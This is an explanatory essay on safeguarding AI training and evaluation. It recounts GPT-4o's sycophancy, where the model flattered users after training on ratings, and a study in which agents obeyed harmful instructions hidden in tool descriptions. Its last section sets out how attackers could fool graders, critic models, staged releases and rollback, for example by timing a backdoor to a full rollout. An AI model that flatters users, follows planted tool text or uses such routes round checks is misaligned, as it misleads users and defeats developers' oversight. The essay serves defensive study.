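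A small change in the weight given to user ratings can change which answer earns the higher total reward. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer one point more than a flattering one, while user ratings give the flattering answer two points more. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the frank answer leads 0.7 to 0.6. If the ratings stay the same but their share rises to 40%, the flattering answer leads 0.8 to 0.6.

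The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the favourable results from users.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching the model's flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to seek, so people who liked flattery could approve of it both during training and in the trial. The expert testers were more independent and had doubts about the model, but they had no power to stop the release.

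The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had a working earlier version, but a slower release would have exposed fewer people.

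OpenAI then said that problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, could block a release even when user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned fuller release notes that included known limitations, and an optional early testing phase for some updates. In an earlier statement, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

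OpenAI did not promise to stop using ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because its possible failures are poorly understood. But removing ratings entirely would discard evidence of real mistakes, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The case supports limiting the influence of ratings and testing the result with a different kind of evidence.

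### Who may change the standard

Adding a reward based on user ratings to GPT-4o's training changed the standard for judging the model's answers, even if every rating was sincere. Changing a test, a reference answer, a grading instruction or a pass mark can also change that standard. A developer who carefully controls changes to the model but lets anyone adjust these items leaves an easier way to influence it.

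A standard can't stay fixed forever, because the world changes. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes this problem in OSWorld, a test of agents that use computers. Part of the test looked for a page element that a website had since removed, so it marked correct actions as wrong. Such outdated checks understated agents' performance by 28 percentage points. Using them as a reward in training would have penalised correct behaviour.

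The process behind *sudo L7* separates writing the standard from approving it. Whoever writes a task also writes its grading criteria, and an experienced engineer reviews them. If the two can't agree, a more senior reviewer decides. For a correction loop, it would also make sense to bar both the people who supply feedback and the system being trained from approving changes. Someone whose performance is judged by the score should not be the only approver.

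The record of a change should include the old and new versions, the reason, who proposed and approved it, and the date. Heiner and colleagues disclose that they reworded about half of the benchmark's requests after launch, tidied the grading instructions and changed how many times they grade each attempt. They warn that current scores differ from those at launch, but they report only the current scores, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from each change.

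Scoring the old and new versions of a model under both the old and new standards would show whether an apparent gain comes from the model or from the changed standard. Suppose the old model scores 80% under the old standard, and the new model scores 86% under the new one. If the new model scores only 79% under the old standard, the apparent gain comes from the changed standard, and the developer should ask whether that change was justified.

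Stored results make such comparisons easier. The *sudo L7* grader judges each criterion without information about how serious a failure would be, and the software applies the seriousness levels afterwards, so the developers can change the pass rule and recalculate old scores without regrading the work. Stored runs also helped Dastidar correct a published score. Regrading 803 runs showed that the company had combined single attempts with the best of several attempts, and the score fell from 77.6% to 75.2%.

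### Self-correction as a defence

Self-correction can also protect a system from an attack that gets past its other defences. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with tools whose descriptions hid harmful instructions. The eight models carried out the harmful action in 72% to nearly 100% of cases on average. A filter on incoming instructions reduced the rate for GPT-4o only from 99.7% to 84.4% and didn't reduce it for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

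Some agents ran the poisoned tool, saw that the result, such as a deleted file, conflicted with what the user wanted, and tried to undo it without being told to. The researchers saw this mainly in DeepSeek and Claude models when reading the agents' logs. They don't report how often it happened, and the models are now old, so the finding shows only that such recovery is possible.

A poisoned tool's description may make a harmful step look necessary, but the result of that step gives the agent new evidence that the attacker may not control. An agent that never revised its beliefs would ignore this evidence. Developers can make recovery more likely by keeping backups and letting the agent compare its files before and after each action. Restoring a file doesn't help if the tool has already sent its contents to the attacker, so actions that can't be undone need approval in advance.

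### When the attacker knows the design

An attacker who can't reach an isolated grader can still influence what it reads. The grader has to examine the submitted work, which may contain a plausible error or text that misleads it. Comparing the grading program with its official release also doesn't protect against an insider who has corrupted the release itself.

An attacker who knows which checks a program runs can put the fault in behaviour the program never tests. New test inputs rarely reveal a backdoor that needs a particular trigger. Adding tests leaves less behaviour unchecked but doesn't cover all of it, and keeping some tests secret works only until they leak.

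An attacker who knows which models serve as critics can practise on them in private. The strong correlations between leading models suggest that an error chosen to fool one may often fool the others. Changing the critics from time to time would make this harder, though an attacker could instead look for weaknesses common to most available models. Human critics provide a different kind of check, but an attacker may be able to recruit or impersonate some of them.

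A reference set with 20 questions per subject can't reliably detect a false belief about one minor fact. An attacker who has seen the questions can also leave those answers correct and change the answers to related questions. The attacker can get around a staged release by waiting until the new version reaches everyone before using a backdoor. Slowing the release doesn't help if the backdoor produces no unusual behaviour in the meantime.

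Records of origin identify an account, but not necessarily the person using it. An attacker can use many accounts, take over trusted ones or publish false material that honest users then repeat. In the last case, the records would correctly identify the users, but removing all their feedback would punish people who had been misled.

Attackers can exploit even rollback to stop a system from learning something true. They can submit a true correction together with obviously poisoned data and let the developer find the poison. A developer who deletes everything from that source will also delete the correction, and may distrust the next person who reports the same error. Checking each claim before deleting it would save the correction, but the poisoned version would stay in use longer unless the developer first withdrew the whole update.
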